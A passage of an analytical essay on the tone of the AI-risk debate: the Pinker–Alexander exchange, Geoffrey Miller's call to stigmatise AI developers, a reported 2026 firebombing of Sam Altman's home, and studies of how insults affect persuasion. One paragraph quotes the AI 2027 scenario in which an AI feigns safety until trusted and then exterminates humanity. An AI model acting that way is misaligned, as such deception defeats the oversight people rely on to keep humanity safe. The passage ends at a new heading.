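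Pinker also didn't keep to his own distinction. When he told Alexander "You are taking my criticisms of AI-existential-risk claims personally", he was commenting on Alexander's psychology, and he attributed the complaint to hurt feelings instead of checking whether the posts existed. He also put a small dig among the compliments, saying he shared Alexander's commitment to rationality and effective altruism "at least in their original, lower-case versions".

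### Alexander's reply

Alexander's October letter is openly personal. He wrote that it would be "viscerally satisfying" to read Pinker's words aloud on a stage and "watch you squirm". Some of this is comedy (he also claimed that podcasters eager to host the debate had hired the team from *Inception* to plant the idea in Pinker's dreams). But two weeks earlier he had complained that Pinker wanted people like him laughed out of the room, and now he was imagining an audience enjoying Pinker's embarrassment, the same kind of treatment he had objected to.

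Whether Pinker was "dishonorable" depends mostly on the posts in the September list. The word is severe but arguable if he knowingly spread jibes about strangers' private lives to a large audience, and wrong if he mostly called scenarios preposterous. To be consistent, Alexander would also have to apply it to advocates who do what he accuses Pinker of doing. The previous exchanges include several candidates, such as the readers who attributed LeCun's opinions to his salary.

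The letter looks even stranger beside Alexander's *Rule Thinkers In, Not Out* (2019), in which he made fun of people who said they had lost all respect for Pinker over his remarks about AI. He wrote that Pinker was "a black box who occasionally spits out ideas" for them to evaluate, not their father or youth pastor. Alexander could fairly reply that in 2019 he was discussing how to use a thinker's ideas, while in 2026 he was objecting to how a thinker treated other people. Still, a reader who followed the 2019 advice would skip the part about honour and go straight to the arguments.

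Alexander did answer those arguments. Pinker's first argument was that doomers treat intelligence as a single quantity that runs from animals through dull and clever humans up to a superintelligence with "perfect omniscience". Pinker said that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replied that his argument doesn't require omniscience. He said that GPT-6 is smarter than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, that later models will be smarter still, and that at some point they will surpass humans.

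Alexander also uses evidence from Pinker's own field, psychology, against him. Psychologists have long found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern they call *g*, which Pinker has written about. Alexander cites studies that found something similar in rats, primates and birds. He adds that the AI models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in those skills. This is a strong reply to the claim that intelligence doesn't come in amounts. It is a weaker reply to the point about experiments, since a machine that is better at everything may still have to wait for a cell culture to grow.

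*Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026) also summarises Alexander's arguments that machines can acquire goals their builders never intended and that people will hand power over to them. Alexander's letter contained insults, but it also answered Pinker.

### Is a poor track record a fair argument?

Alexander also told Pinker that he had been wrong about AI for years, and gave three examples. According to Alexander, Pinker first found it implausible in 2019, around the time of GPT-2, that AI would get much more intelligent.

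The second example is the 2022 argument, which also involved the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Marcus had noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed at simple questions, such as how many trophies are on a table if you put two there and then add another. Alexander predicted that larger models would get such questions right, and says that Pinker guessed they wouldn't. GPT-4 could do the addition in the trophy question. Alexander points out that by October 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved Navier–Stokes, a famous problem about the equations that govern flowing liquids and gases.

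The third comes from a 2023 interview. Pinker noted that AI at the time couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and said, "I doubt it will improve exponentially."

Alexander's argument is personal but fair, because a forecaster's record is good evidence of how much his judgement is worth, and better evidence than his salary or his prizes. A poor record, unlike being male, can also be improved by forecasting better. The argument would be a fallacy if Alexander had concluded that Pinker's reasoning must be wrong because his predictions were. Alexander's conclusion was more modest. He expects each generation of AI to beat the last one, accepts that progress will level off eventually, and says that nobody has given a good reason why it should stop just short of human ability.

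Alexander stretches the evidence when he says that at each stage Pinker seemed to find any further gain in intelligence implausible. A person who doubts that AI will improve *exponentially* may well expect it to improve. The criticism about the trophies is fairer.

Pinker's record also concerns what AI can do, whereas the quarrel was about whether AI will kill us. His mistakes greatly weaken the argument that we are safe because AI will stay stupid, but not his other argument, that an intelligent machine wouldn't necessarily seek power.

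An advocate who cites Pinker's record must, in fairness, let optimists cite the records of advocates. But forecasts of extinction are hard to score. Suppose Alexander gives extinction a 25% chance and a sceptic gives it 1%. If humanity survives, the sceptic will have given that outcome 99% and Alexander 75%, so survival favours the sceptic's forecast by only about four to three. Nobody would be left to score the forecasts after an extinction. Forecasts of what AI will be able to do in two or three years are a much better test of both men. Pinker said something similar in September, when he asked whether bets shouldn't be about predictions that people can verify rather than which debater wins over an audience.

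### Pinker's essay

In November Pinker chose a better target than the paperclip scenario, quoting a long passage from the "race" ending of AI 2027. In it, an AI cures most diseases, ends poverty, waits until people believe they have made it safe, and then exterminates them because they are in its way. Alexander had put his name to AI 2027, and Pinker introduced him warmly as a "blogger extraordinaire".

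Pinker's account of the forecast is misleading about dates. He reports that Alexander puts the chance of extinction between one in five and one in three, says that Alexander "has not given dates", and then adds that 2027, "about six weeks from now", was the forecasters' most likely year. A reader would naturally conclude that they expected everyone to be dead by the end of 2027. In fact, 2027 was their most likely year for the arrival of AI that outperforms people, and the passage Pinker had just quoted puts the killing in mid-2030. He does mention that their median estimates were later, which softens the error but doesn't correct it.

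Pinker offered arguments as well as mockery. In the essay, by Robbins's account, he develops his view of intelligence as a mechanism, claims that an AI's dependence on chips and electricity supplied by people is insurance against an apocalypse, and lists safeguards such as making companies pay for the harm they cause. Advocates can dispute each of these points without discussing Pinker himself.

Some of Pinker's ridicule is less careful. Robbins quotes him calling probabilities of doom "moods with decimal points". It's a good joke, and it's fair to question such probabilities, since there are no past extinctions by AI from which to calculate a rate. But the joke doesn't fit Alexander, who gives a rough range of one in five to one in three, with no decimal points. It is also exactly the kind of zinger that Pinker had given as a reason to avoid debates.

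Pinker and Alexander were most alike in how they argued about whether AI systems might suffer. Pinker called concern about this "depraved", according to Robbins, while Alexander compared people who dismiss it to the surgeons who once operated on infants without anaesthetic. Although Pinker applied the word to a concern, only a person can be depraved, so his distinction between ideas and people does little to defend him here. Alexander's comparison is also harsh, but it at least contains an argument, which is that confident experts have denied real pain before.

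### How others judged it

Robbins wrote her verdict as satire, in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, and scored the contest two and a half to one for Pinker. She gave him a point for "moods with decimal points" and deducted half a point for using fifty pages. The score is weak evidence of who argued more fairly, because her Rand assumes that a machine "wants nothing", which is one of the main things in dispute, and awards no points for accuracy about the opponent.

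Her complaint about both men is more useful. She saw "more evasion than quarrel", because they agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. She wrote that all the public could see was "a frightened man and a calm man". She overstates the agreement a little, since she also reports that Alexander wants a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours if alignment research fails. But readers who came for the argument could easily have missed how much the two men agreed on.

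Neither man seems to have changed his mind about AI. On 15 October Alexander was still defending the warnings as sincere, in his essay arguing that they are not a corporate plot. On 27 November, four days after Pinker's long essay, Shermer interviewed Pinker on a podcast about whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power and where estimates of our odds of extinction come from (*AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, Shermer 2026).

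Pinker had been more persuasive in an earlier, quieter conversation. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, the writer Richard Hanania published an email discussion that began after Pinker read his article on diminishing returns to intelligence. Hanania said that talking to Pinker and Robin Hanson had shifted his own views "quite a bit". But one of Hanania's readers, who also admired Pinker, objected that Pinker had ignored the best replies to his arguments for years. The reader didn't blame him much, and guessed that Pinker was doing what everyone does with subjects they don't take very seriously.

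## Should advocates publicly condemn the people who build and defend AI?

Most advocates who insult optimists seem to do it out of irritation, but in 2025 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued on LessWrong that advocates should do it deliberately, calling the people driving AI forward evil and shaming them until they stop. He was replying to an essay by Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, who had asked advocates for something easier to defend.

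### What Soares asked for

Soares made his case in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he and Yudkowsky work. He complains that people who fear extinction talk about smaller dangers because those sound more respectable. At a dinner with an elected official, he urged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest warning any of them gave was that future AIs might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied, "My worries are much bigger than that," and described superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years.

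Soares thinks timidity also looks suspicious. His example is SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. A friend who helped write it thought a slightly weaker version might have passed. Soares concluded that politicians had never understood the bill as a response to an extinction threat, because people who expected everyone to die would presumably ask for more than annual reports.

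His main evidence that bluntness works is the advance praise for his book with Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. He admits that most elected officials and most people in AI declined to comment. So some serious people will listen to a blunt warning about AI, but it doesn't follow that they would listen to advocates calling named people evil.

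Soares didn't ask advocates to condemn people who build AI. In a footnote, he says that "cowardice" refers to the content of what people say, not their tone, and that perceived arrogance can cause a backlash. His examples of courage, in the comments on the LessWrong copy, *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger*, include telling someone that AI is their "most likely cause of death". They also include a developer admitting that nobody should be allowed to race towards superintelligence, but that he is building it anyway because he expects to do it better than the next guy. One reader noticed that the courageous examples all state what the speaker believes and leave the listener free to disagree, while the cowardly ones use phrases like "we can all agree". Someone who works at an AI company can have the courage Soares describes, even though Miller wanted advocates to condemn that person.

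### Miller's case for stigma

Miller agreed with Soares but said technical warnings weren't enough. He said advocates also had to judge the "flesh-and-blood people" responsible, including those who lead, work for, fund or lobby for AI companies, or defend them on social media. He called these people "traitors to our species" and said advocates should stigmatise and ostracise them. After a few months of shame and despair, he said, they should get a chance to redeem themselves by blowing the whistle on their former employers and joining the campaign.

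Miller's main reason comes from moral psychology. People morally judge other people, he says, and not just actions or abstractions like an arms race. If someone threatens your children, you denounce him, and if you don't, onlookers conclude that the threat wasn't real. Advocates who say that AI companies are endangering every child on Earth, but treat the staff as respected colleagues, therefore sound as if they don't believe it, he argues. Miller blames this on friendship, because many advocates know people at the AI labs as neighbours, housemates or old school friends, and still think of them as part of the same tribe.

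Miller also points out that campaigners made slavery, landmines and chemical weapons shameful as well as illegal. He doubts that governments could enforce a ban on superintelligence without similar stigma, because he thinks police won't use force against rich and determined developers unless they believe the law is righteous. Another commenter warns that calling people evil would close off communication and polarise the debate. Miller agrees that it would, but says that advocates have tried a decade of open communication and mutual respect, that well-meaning people have joined the companies to nudge them towards safety, and that "None of that has worked."

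The point about enforcement is good, since laws that nobody respects are hard to apply. But Miller's historical examples mostly involve campaigners stigmatising a practice or a weapon, so they support condemning AI development at least as much as condemning its developers. Slavery and landmines were also already doing visible harm, whereas extinction from AI is a forecast. And the failure of ten years of courtesy doesn't show that hostility would have worked better.

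Miller's charge also covers people it doesn't fit. He says industry workers have heard the arguments and carry on even though their own bosses admit the danger. That might describe an executive who thinks there is a 25% chance of disaster, but not LeCun, who thinks the warnings are overblown, or somebody who defends AI online because she expects it to cure her father's illness. Calling her evil judges her by a risk she doesn't believe in, which was also the problem with calling optimists suicidal.

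His argument about sincerity would also justify optimists in condemning advocates. Andreessen believes that delaying AI will cause deaths, which he called "a form of murder". If people who take a threat to life seriously must denounce whoever is responsible, Andreessen was doing his duty, and advocates shouldn't complain about it.

Soares says that people who ask for feeble laws don't sound as if they expect extinction, and Miller extends this inference to people who won't condemn anyone. Some critics of AI safety go further and say that advocates can't really expect extinction, because anyone who did would turn to violence. Advocates find this infuriating, and rightly answer that a person can expect a disaster and still think violence is wrong or would make things worse. The same answer applies to Miller's argument, because an advocate can believe that AI developers are endangering everyone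 and still think that calling them evil is inaccurate or useless.

### Condemning the work or the worker

Most people who answered Miller disagreed with him, though few were gentle about the AI companies. One retold a story from the Talmud in which Rabbi Meir prays for the death of hooligans who have been tormenting him. His wife, Berurya, points out that the psalm he relies on asks for sins to cease, not sinners. The commenter thought advocates could say "The work you're doing is evil" but not "you are evil", because the second makes gradual change harder for the person. However, the same commenter then called several famous people evil by name.

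Ben Pace, another commenter, wrote that if you call someone evil and turn out to be wrong, you can't just say "oops", because you have told other people to shun him and take away his power. Pace also thought that many people at AI companies were doing something terrible that they wouldn't do in other circumstances, so "evil" described their character poorly. He preferred to say that they were committing an atrocity, and he thought it would probably be reasonable for a body like the United Nations to try to prosecute and imprison nearly everyone at the big AI companies.

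Pace's version is more accurate than Miller's. Whether building superintelligence is an atrocity depends on how dangerous it is, which people can argue about with evidence, but neither man was in a position to know the characters of thousands of strangers well enough to call them evil.

Drake, a reader whom Miller called an industry insider, thought most AI lab workers ranged from people of unremarkable character who tell themselves a vague story about doing good to principled people trying their best. Drake thought working at a tobacco company took a worse moral failure, though AI could do far more damage, and added that we would all be in much less danger if only evil people could end the world. Miller replied that this was "special pleading", a charge that is itself a circumstantial ad hominem. He also argued that tobacco kills about 8 million people a year while superintelligence could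 kill 8 billion, so tobacco work seems worse only because campaigners have already stigmatised it. His argument leaves out that hardly anyone at a tobacco company can still doubt that cigarettes kill, whereas many people at AI companies honestly doubt that their work will.

The most practical objection was about credibility. A commenter, Knight, wrote that calling someone evil starts a "moral-duel", in which onlookers have to decide whether the accused or the accuser is the bad guy. In Knight's example, a meat eater loses the duel if 90% of people are vegetarian, but if only 1% are, a vegetarian who calls everyone else evil loses it and costs the movement some of the goodwill it needs to grow. Knight thought that AI warnings were especially vulnerable because they sound like science fiction.

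Miller replied that most people are already worried about AI but don't realise they are in the majority. Knight himself had cited a survey in which 55% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority and 12% disagreed. Another reader added that a vegan who calls meat eating murder is accusing nearly everyone listening, while very few people build AI, so most listeners needn't feel accused. Both replies weaken the comparison with vegetarianism. But someone can agree that a risk deserves priority without thinking OpenAI's researchers are evil, and Miller's plan needs a majority to think they are evil.

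Knight had also noticed that it is awkward to cite people as authorities and then call them evil. When a sceptical reader said that people were split on whether AI threatens our existence, Miller pointed to a 2023 statement on extinction risk signed by leading scientists and the heads of AI companies. Soares recommends a similar appeal to "Nobel laureates and lab heads". Citing people while condemning them isn't contradictory, because a tobacco executive who admits that cigarettes kill is convincing whatever we think of him. But a public that has learned to despise AI executives may also stop believing their warnings.

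### An answer from one of the targets

Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, joined the discussion as one of the people Miller wanted to stigmatise. He doubted the tactic would work and said the thread did not make him want to talk to people who held such positions. He compared the tactic to the methods the animal rights group PETA uses to promote veganism, which he didn't think worked very well either.

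By then the commenters were arguing about Adolf Eichmann, who directed the deportation of Jews to Nazi death camps. One had raised him as an example of a man who was evil at work and apparently decent at home. Another quoted a phrase about careerism without moral evaluation and hinted that it might remind readers of somebody. Barak, much of whose extended family died in the Holocaust, called the Nazi comparisons abhorrent. That commenter, who is also Jewish, replied that "the comparisons invite themselves". Pace thought that hinting at the comparison made it worse, because its targets couldn't easily answer it.

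One reader told Barak that if the reader's beliefs about AI were even roughly right, people at the labs were committing the greatest atrocity in history. The reader added that Barak should see why a sane person could think so. Barak toned down a sarcastic comment and said he did his work because he took the risk very seriously.

Barak isn't a neutral judge of whether shaming works, because anyone would rather not be shamed. Miller was also trying to influence voters, police officers and graduates deciding where to work, and Barak can't speak for them. But Barak was a promising candidate for stigma to win over within the industry, since he reads the forum, had preordered Soares and Yudkowsky's book and already worries about the danger. Stigma made him less willing to talk. Jacob Coxon did roughly what Miller hoped people would do when he left Anthropic the following year and denounced the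 industry, but there is no evidence that stigma influenced him.

Soares's essay was about how to talk to politicians, but much of the discussion beneath it had turned to Eichmann, and he tried to bring it back to the topic. He thought it was relevant to ask whether an advocate who privately considers the work evil shows a lack of courage by not saying so. But he described the question of whether people at AI companies are evil as "sliding into the controversy attractor" and asked readers to resist it.

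### Critch on making enemies

In *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* (March 2026), Andrew Critch, a mathematician who used to work at MIRI, argues more broadly that talking about people as enemies helps to make them enemies. He says that if two groups become convinced they must destroy each other, they stop looking for agreements that would benefit both, and the resulting conflict could end in catastrophe. He doesn't object to conflict itself, which he thinks can be constructive when both sides want a solution.

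Critch grades the behaviour by how public and emphatic it is. In the mildest case, someone privately asks Alice whether two leaders hate each other, and she says she isn't sure. In the worst, she tells one of them in a high-profile post that the other hates him and wants to destroy him. His real example is a tweet in which Yudkowsky told Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, that AI company leaders would "discard you like used toilet paper" if they could. Critch didn't think they would, and he was surprised that so few people had asked whether it helps to set military leaders against AI developers.

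Some invented numbers show how a remark like this could do damage. Suppose a government gains 10 by cooperating with a trustworthy AI company, loses 30 by cooperating with a treacherous one, and gains nothing by refusing. If the probability that the company is trustworthy is *p*, cooperating is worth

10*p* − 30(1 − *p*) = 40*p* − 30,

which is positive only when *p* is above 75%. At 80%, cooperating is worth 2. If a tweet lowers the estimate to 70%, cooperating is worth −2 and the government refuses, although it still thinks the company is probably trustworthy.

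The same numbers illustrate the main objection to Critch. If the company really is treacherous, the tweet has saved the government 30. One reader pointed out that enmity is often one-sided, and that a group may be worse off for not knowing that somebody is treating it as an enemy. People who warn about enemies usually believe they are speaking to such a group. Critch agreed that a warning can help, but he didn't think Yudkowsky was giving one, because Yudkowsky had promoted hostility towards both Hegseth and Anthropic's Amodei across several posts. The reader reread the tweet and thought it was meant to warn political leaders in general about the people who run AI companies. Even so, the warning was a guess about what those people would do with power they don't yet have.

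Another reader brought up the hostility between Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and thought it obvious to anyone who had followed their history. Some proposals for governing AI assume that the heads of the leading companies can work together. If everyone who knows about the hostility keeps quiet to avoid promoting enmity, officials will make plans that depend on cooperation they can't get. This argument is hard to answer, because the silence would mislead people without anyone lying.

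Critch concedes it is hard to judge whether the harm outweighs the benefits of open discussion, and he offers no evidence about how often a hostile remark leads to a real conflict. His practical advice doesn't depend on either point, because someone who believes two leaders are enemies can still choose how often to say so, and to whom.

### The attack on Altman's home

A month after Critch's post, on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. It set fire to the top of a gate but injured nobody. Prosecutors say that the attacker was Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, and that less than an hour later he went to OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn down the building. Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that he was carrying incendiary devices,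 kerosene and a document about "our impending extinction" when police arrested him.

He faces federal and state prosecutions. The federal charges are attempted damage and destruction of property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to ten. California has brought eight charges, including attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, for Altman and a security guard. Newsday (2026) reports that he pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May.

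Prosecutors say his motive was opposition to AI. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the document was titled "Your Last Warning", called for the killing of AI executives and their investors, and listed names and addresses. The US attorney said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed it was meant to change public policy. In Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, San Francisco's district attorney calls the attack an attempt to kill Altman for his work on AI.

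At his bail hearing in May, his lawyers told the judge that he had started seeing a psychiatrist in February and had more than one diagnosis. The prosecutor replied that he had spent weeks planning, which included renting a car, getting a gun and driving from Texas. Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* reports that the judge accepted that he might be "seriously mentally ill" but kept him in jail to protect the public. By July his lawyer was saying that he had been in acute psychosis during the attack, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

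Both accounts could be true. Illness might explain why one person acts on a fear when millions who share it do not, and what he had read might explain why he chose Altman. Neither side's lawyers are neutral, and the evidence was still untested at the July hearing.

### Who blamed the rhetoric

Hours after the attack, Altman asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics" and to have fewer explosions in fewer homes, "figuratively and literally". He also said that fear about AI is justified. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global policy, says in Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* that some of the talk about AI is "not necessarily responsible" and has consequences. He describes doomers as people with a "very, very negative and dark view of humanity".

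That description is inaccurate. Most people who campaign against extinction do so because they like humanity and want it to survive, and their pessimism is about AI. Gizmodo's writer complained instead that the executives now telling everyone to calm down had spread the fear themselves. Altman said in 2015 that AI would "most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", and later signed a public warning about extinction.

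Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher, made the harshest accusation, telling Fortune that groups such as PauseAI and Stop AI can radicalise people. She asked how long "the people fueling AI panic" expected to avoid responsibility. Wes Martin quotes her in *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails*, a RealClearMarkets opinion piece that makes the case against the rhetoric. By Martin's account, Moreno-Gama became a self-described "crusader" after reading critics of AI such as Yudkowsky. Months before the attack, he suggested "Luigi'ing some tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the head of an American health insurer. He also asked on Stop AI's forum whether talking about violence would get him banned.

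Martin also cites a case reported by The Atlantic. A co-founder of Stop AI allegedly assaulted a fellow leader after saying that "the nonviolence ship has sailed for me", and then disappeared in November 2025. Callers told police that the co-founder had threatened to kill OpenAI employees, and the company locked down its San Francisco offices. This is the most worrying part of Martin's argument, because it concerns an organiser rather than a young man on a message board.

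Other parts of the article are weaker. Martin counts a shooting near Altman's home two days after the fire as part of the same slide into violence, but Gizmodo reports that the first suspects had left jail and the incident was still under investigation. He says the FBI hasn't released Moreno-Gama's manifesto, but also that it quotes Amodei's phrase about "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He may mean Moreno-Gama's blog. He insists that Amodei bears no responsibility for the violence, but it is hard to see why Yudkowsky should be blamed for his warning if the head of an AI company isn't blamed for a similar one.

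The safety groups condemned the attack at once. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute said that "violence and intimidation of any kind" have no place in the conversation about AI. PauseAI said Moreno-Gama had no role in the group. He had joined its Discord forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though one had been flagged as "ambiguous". His lawyer says he had publicly advocated peaceful measures. On a podcast he had said that "we need to exhaust all our peaceful means", which rules out violence only for the time being.

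### Predictions, accusations and threats

People who blame the rhetoric often conflate a prediction, an accusation and a call to violence. Yudkowsky predicts that building superintelligence will kill everyone. Some advocates call the people building it murderers. The document that police found allegedly urged readers to kill the builders.

A prediction of extinction is a claim about the world, and people who believe it should be free to say so, as bluntly as Soares likes. Such predictions can still have bad effects. If Martin is right about what Moreno-Gama had read, the rhetoric that influenced Moreno-Gama was largely predictions, by Amodei as well as Yudkowsky, so advocates can't assume that only insults are dangerous. But a scientist who believes a deadly virus is about to escape from a laboratory has to warn people, even though somebody might attack the laboratory in response.

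Murder requires intent, so calling AI developers murderers is usually false. An advocate who commented on Critch's post seems to have noticed this. They had compared developers to someone attempting murder, then crossed that out and compared them to a mad scientist who performs life-threatening experiments on people without their consent. Another commenter thought "mass manslaughterer" would be more accurate than "mass murderer", since manslaughter doesn't require an intention to kill. Both accusations are still severe, but they focus on the risk and leave open what the developers want.

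Accuracy matters more with "murderer" than with most insults, because most people think it is right to use force to stop a murder. A listener who takes the word literally already has half of an argument for violence. "Traitors to our species" is similarly dangerous, since people have often thought that traitors deserve to die. Miller wanted shame, whistleblowers and laws that the police would enforce, and he didn't ask anyone to hurt AI developers. But he also wanted the public to feel about developers as a parent feels about a person who threatens their child, and some parents would respond to that person with violence.

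Condemning people is different from urging harm against them, and critics need evidence before they accuse anyone of urging harm. One commenter under Critch's post reasonably complained that LessWrong had become too ready to call people evil merely for assessing the risk differently. The commenter then made a worse accusation without evidence, saying that AI researchers won't listen to people who are "probably not averse to killing them".

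When advocates give the warning, they can also make the practical case against violence. The companies would replace their leaders and carry on. One LessWrong commenter estimated a less than 1% chance that losing every executive at the leading labs would stop AI development, and thought violence would more likely than not set the safety movement back.

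## Does this language persuade people or put them off?

Miller thought that condemning AI developers would turn the public against them, while some of his critics thought it would turn the public against the safety movement instead. Neither side had much evidence, but psychologists and communication researchers have some, mostly from arguments about vaccines, genetically modified food and American politicians.

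A harsh remark can have four audiences. If an advocate calls an investor greedy on a podcast, the listeners may include the investor, people who already agree with him, people who haven't made up their minds, and people on the advocate's own side. The same remark could annoy the investor and his supporters, win over a few of the undecided, and delight the advocate's allies.

The investor is the hardest of these to study, because researchers can't test different insults on someone like Marc Andreessen and compare his reactions. Barak's reply to Miller, that the thread didn't make him want to talk to such people, is only one reaction. We can learn more about everyone else from experiments.

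### Attacks on scientists

*The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which 439 college students rated science claims, each from a named scientist, on a scale from 1 (strongly favour) to 6 (strongly oppose). The claims were invented or obscure, so that nobody would already have an opinion. In one, a Dr Martinez says that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Some claims stood alone, while others came with a sentence criticising the study, the scientist or both. The researchers repeated the experiment with 199 adults from across the United States.

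The table shows how far each kind of sentence moved the average rating towards opposition.

| Content of the extra sentence | Students | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study has a flaw, such as no control group | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| The scientist fabricated data in this study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| The scientist fabricated data in an earlier study | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The scientist has a financial conflict of interest | 0.59 | 0.83 |
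| The scientist's degree is from a university with low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Other researchers consider the scientist sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The conflict of interest did about as much damage as the flaw in the study, though Barnes and colleagues had expected a flaw to do more than a purely personal attack. Its effect size, which is the average shift divided by how much the shifts varied from person to person, was 0.41 among the students and 0.58 among the adults, compared with 0.44 and 0.39 for the flaw. Barnes and colleagues call effects of this size moderate, and the differences among the top four rows are too small to rank them.

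Advocates who mention investors' money can take some encouragement from this, but those who call optimists unserious can't. "Unserious" is an attack on competence, and the two attacks on competence did almost nothing. (Both were mild, though, and one was hearsay, so a specific example of an optimist's incompetence might do better.)

Readers also responded fairly sensibly to the conflict of interest, since they had only the scientist's word to go on. The average rating for one claim started at 3.03, so a shift of 0.6 or 0.8 would move readers from mild support to roughly neutral, much as in the Bayes example about the investor.

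However, Barnes and colleagues didn't test whether readers still discount a claim after seeing good reasons for it. If they do, accusing someone of greed would be an effective way to avoid their argument, and "paid to be doomers" would work just as well against safety researchers. The accusations in the experiment were fictional and readers couldn't check them, so an accusation can persuade people without being true.

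The experiment also presented the extra sentence in a neutral tone on the questionnaire, with no accuser. In a public quarrel, the audience can think less of whoever makes the accusation.

### What readers think of a rude writer

In a study of debates about health, König and Jucks (2019) found that people trusted a speaker more, and considered the information more credible, when the speaker criticised "a series of methodological mistakes" rather than "really dumb methodological mistakes". The mistakes were the same in both versions, so "really dumb" made the speaker less credible without adding to the criticism.

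Studies of aggressive science blogs have produced less consistent results. In *Does being a jerk work?*, Yuan, Besley and Lou (2018) ran two studies of how people respond to a scientist who writes aggressively about risk. The debates were about genetically engineered food and nuclear energy, according to *Understanding the Effects of Aggressive and Polite Communication Styles* (Yuan, 2017). Readers liked the aggressive scientist less, but there were signs that they thought the message was better. *Talking aggressively about GMOs?* (Yuan and Besley, 2018) then reported two more experiments, on genetically modified food, with 229 and 268 people. This time, aggression lowered readers' opinion of both the writer and the message.

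PsyPost's *Study highlights how incivility can backfire in online political discussions* describes three experiments with 356 participants in total. People who saw someone as uncivil also tended to find that person's reasoning less logical, even when the arguments were strong. An advocate who adds an insult to a good argument may therefore make it seem less logical. But the cause may partly run the other way, since people who dislike a conclusion are quicker to call its defender rude.

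The best experimental evidence that harsh language can persuade comes from the pandemic. In the spring of 2020, Chu, Yuan and Liu had 464 students at three American universities read a doctor's letter in favour of staying at home (*Call them COVIDiots*, 2021). In the neutral version, the doctor wrote that "we will get there" if everyone follows instructions based on science. In the aggressive version, the doctor wrote that people would get there as long as "the human's stupidity and selfishness" didn't delay them. Students who read the aggressive letter liked the doctor less but supported lockdown policies a little more, by 0.20 points on a five-point scale.

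That gain leaves out any support the doctor lost by writing in a way students thought inappropriate for a doctor. The researchers estimated that loss at 0.06 points, which reduces the overall gain to about 0.14, and this could well be chance in a sample of this size. Average support across all the students was 4.28 out of 5, so the doctor was mostly writing to people who already agreed.

Chu and colleagues also looked at why the letter might have worked. Students who felt similar to the doctor seem to have taken the anger as a sign that the danger was serious. This is the closest thing to experimental support for Miller's argument that people doubt a threat if nobody denounces those responsible. However, this response accounts for only about 0.04 points of policy support among the students who felt closest to the doctor, and had no clear effect among those who felt most distant. So an advocate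 who uses anger this way needs an audience that already sees him as one of them, and most voters may not see someone who posts on LessWrong that way.

### The target's supporters and the speaker's own

Attacking someone is probably least likely to win over people who already agree with him. In *It's Global Warming, Stupid*, Yuan tested aggressive blog posts about climate change on 423 people. The more aggressive style was more likely to cause *reactance*, the urge to resist when someone seems to be pushing you, and responses varied with people's politics. Chu and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people preferred an aggressive writer to a polite one on genetically modified food, but only if they already liked such food. They also cite evidence that aggression hurts a writer's likeability more among readers who disagree.

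On this evidence, Andreessen's admirers would react badly to someone calling him greedy, and safety advocates would rather enjoy it. But research on politicians suggests that insults can put off even allies. In *The Montagu Principle*, Frimer and Skitka (2018) found that incivility lowered approval of the politicians who used it, even among their own base. This contradicts the popular idea that politicians please their most loyal supporters by insulting opponents. In Pacific Standard's *Are Trump's Tweets Self-Defeating?*, they add that these politicians "gain no advantage in how people perceive their opponents".

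Feinberg and Frimer later asked whether rude politicians at least get people to listen. According to PsyPost's *Study suggests politicians' incivility on social media tends to backfire* (2023), they compared the incivility of Donald Trump's and Joe Biden's tweets with the number of followers each man gained the next day. They also had 1,479 people read politicians' civil or uncivil statements and rate how much they wanted to hear more, and gave another 604 people speeches by fictional politicians. Writing for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Feinberg concludes that people find incivility morally distasteful and don't want to hear more, "even if you catch their attention".

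If this also holds for AI, advocates might not notice. An advocate who insults an optimist online hears from allies who enjoyed it and from opponents he can dismiss as biased, but not from readers who quietly stop following him.

Jokes may be an exception. In an experiment on scientists' use of humour about AI on Twitter/X, Frank, Cacciatore and colleagues found that the more amused people were, the more they liked the scientist. This might help explain why a line such as Pinker's "moods with decimal points" can benefit its author. But people may laugh more readily at jokes by someone they already like, and the experiment tested jokes about AI, which may affect readers differently from jokes about an opponent.

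### How a radical can help a moderate

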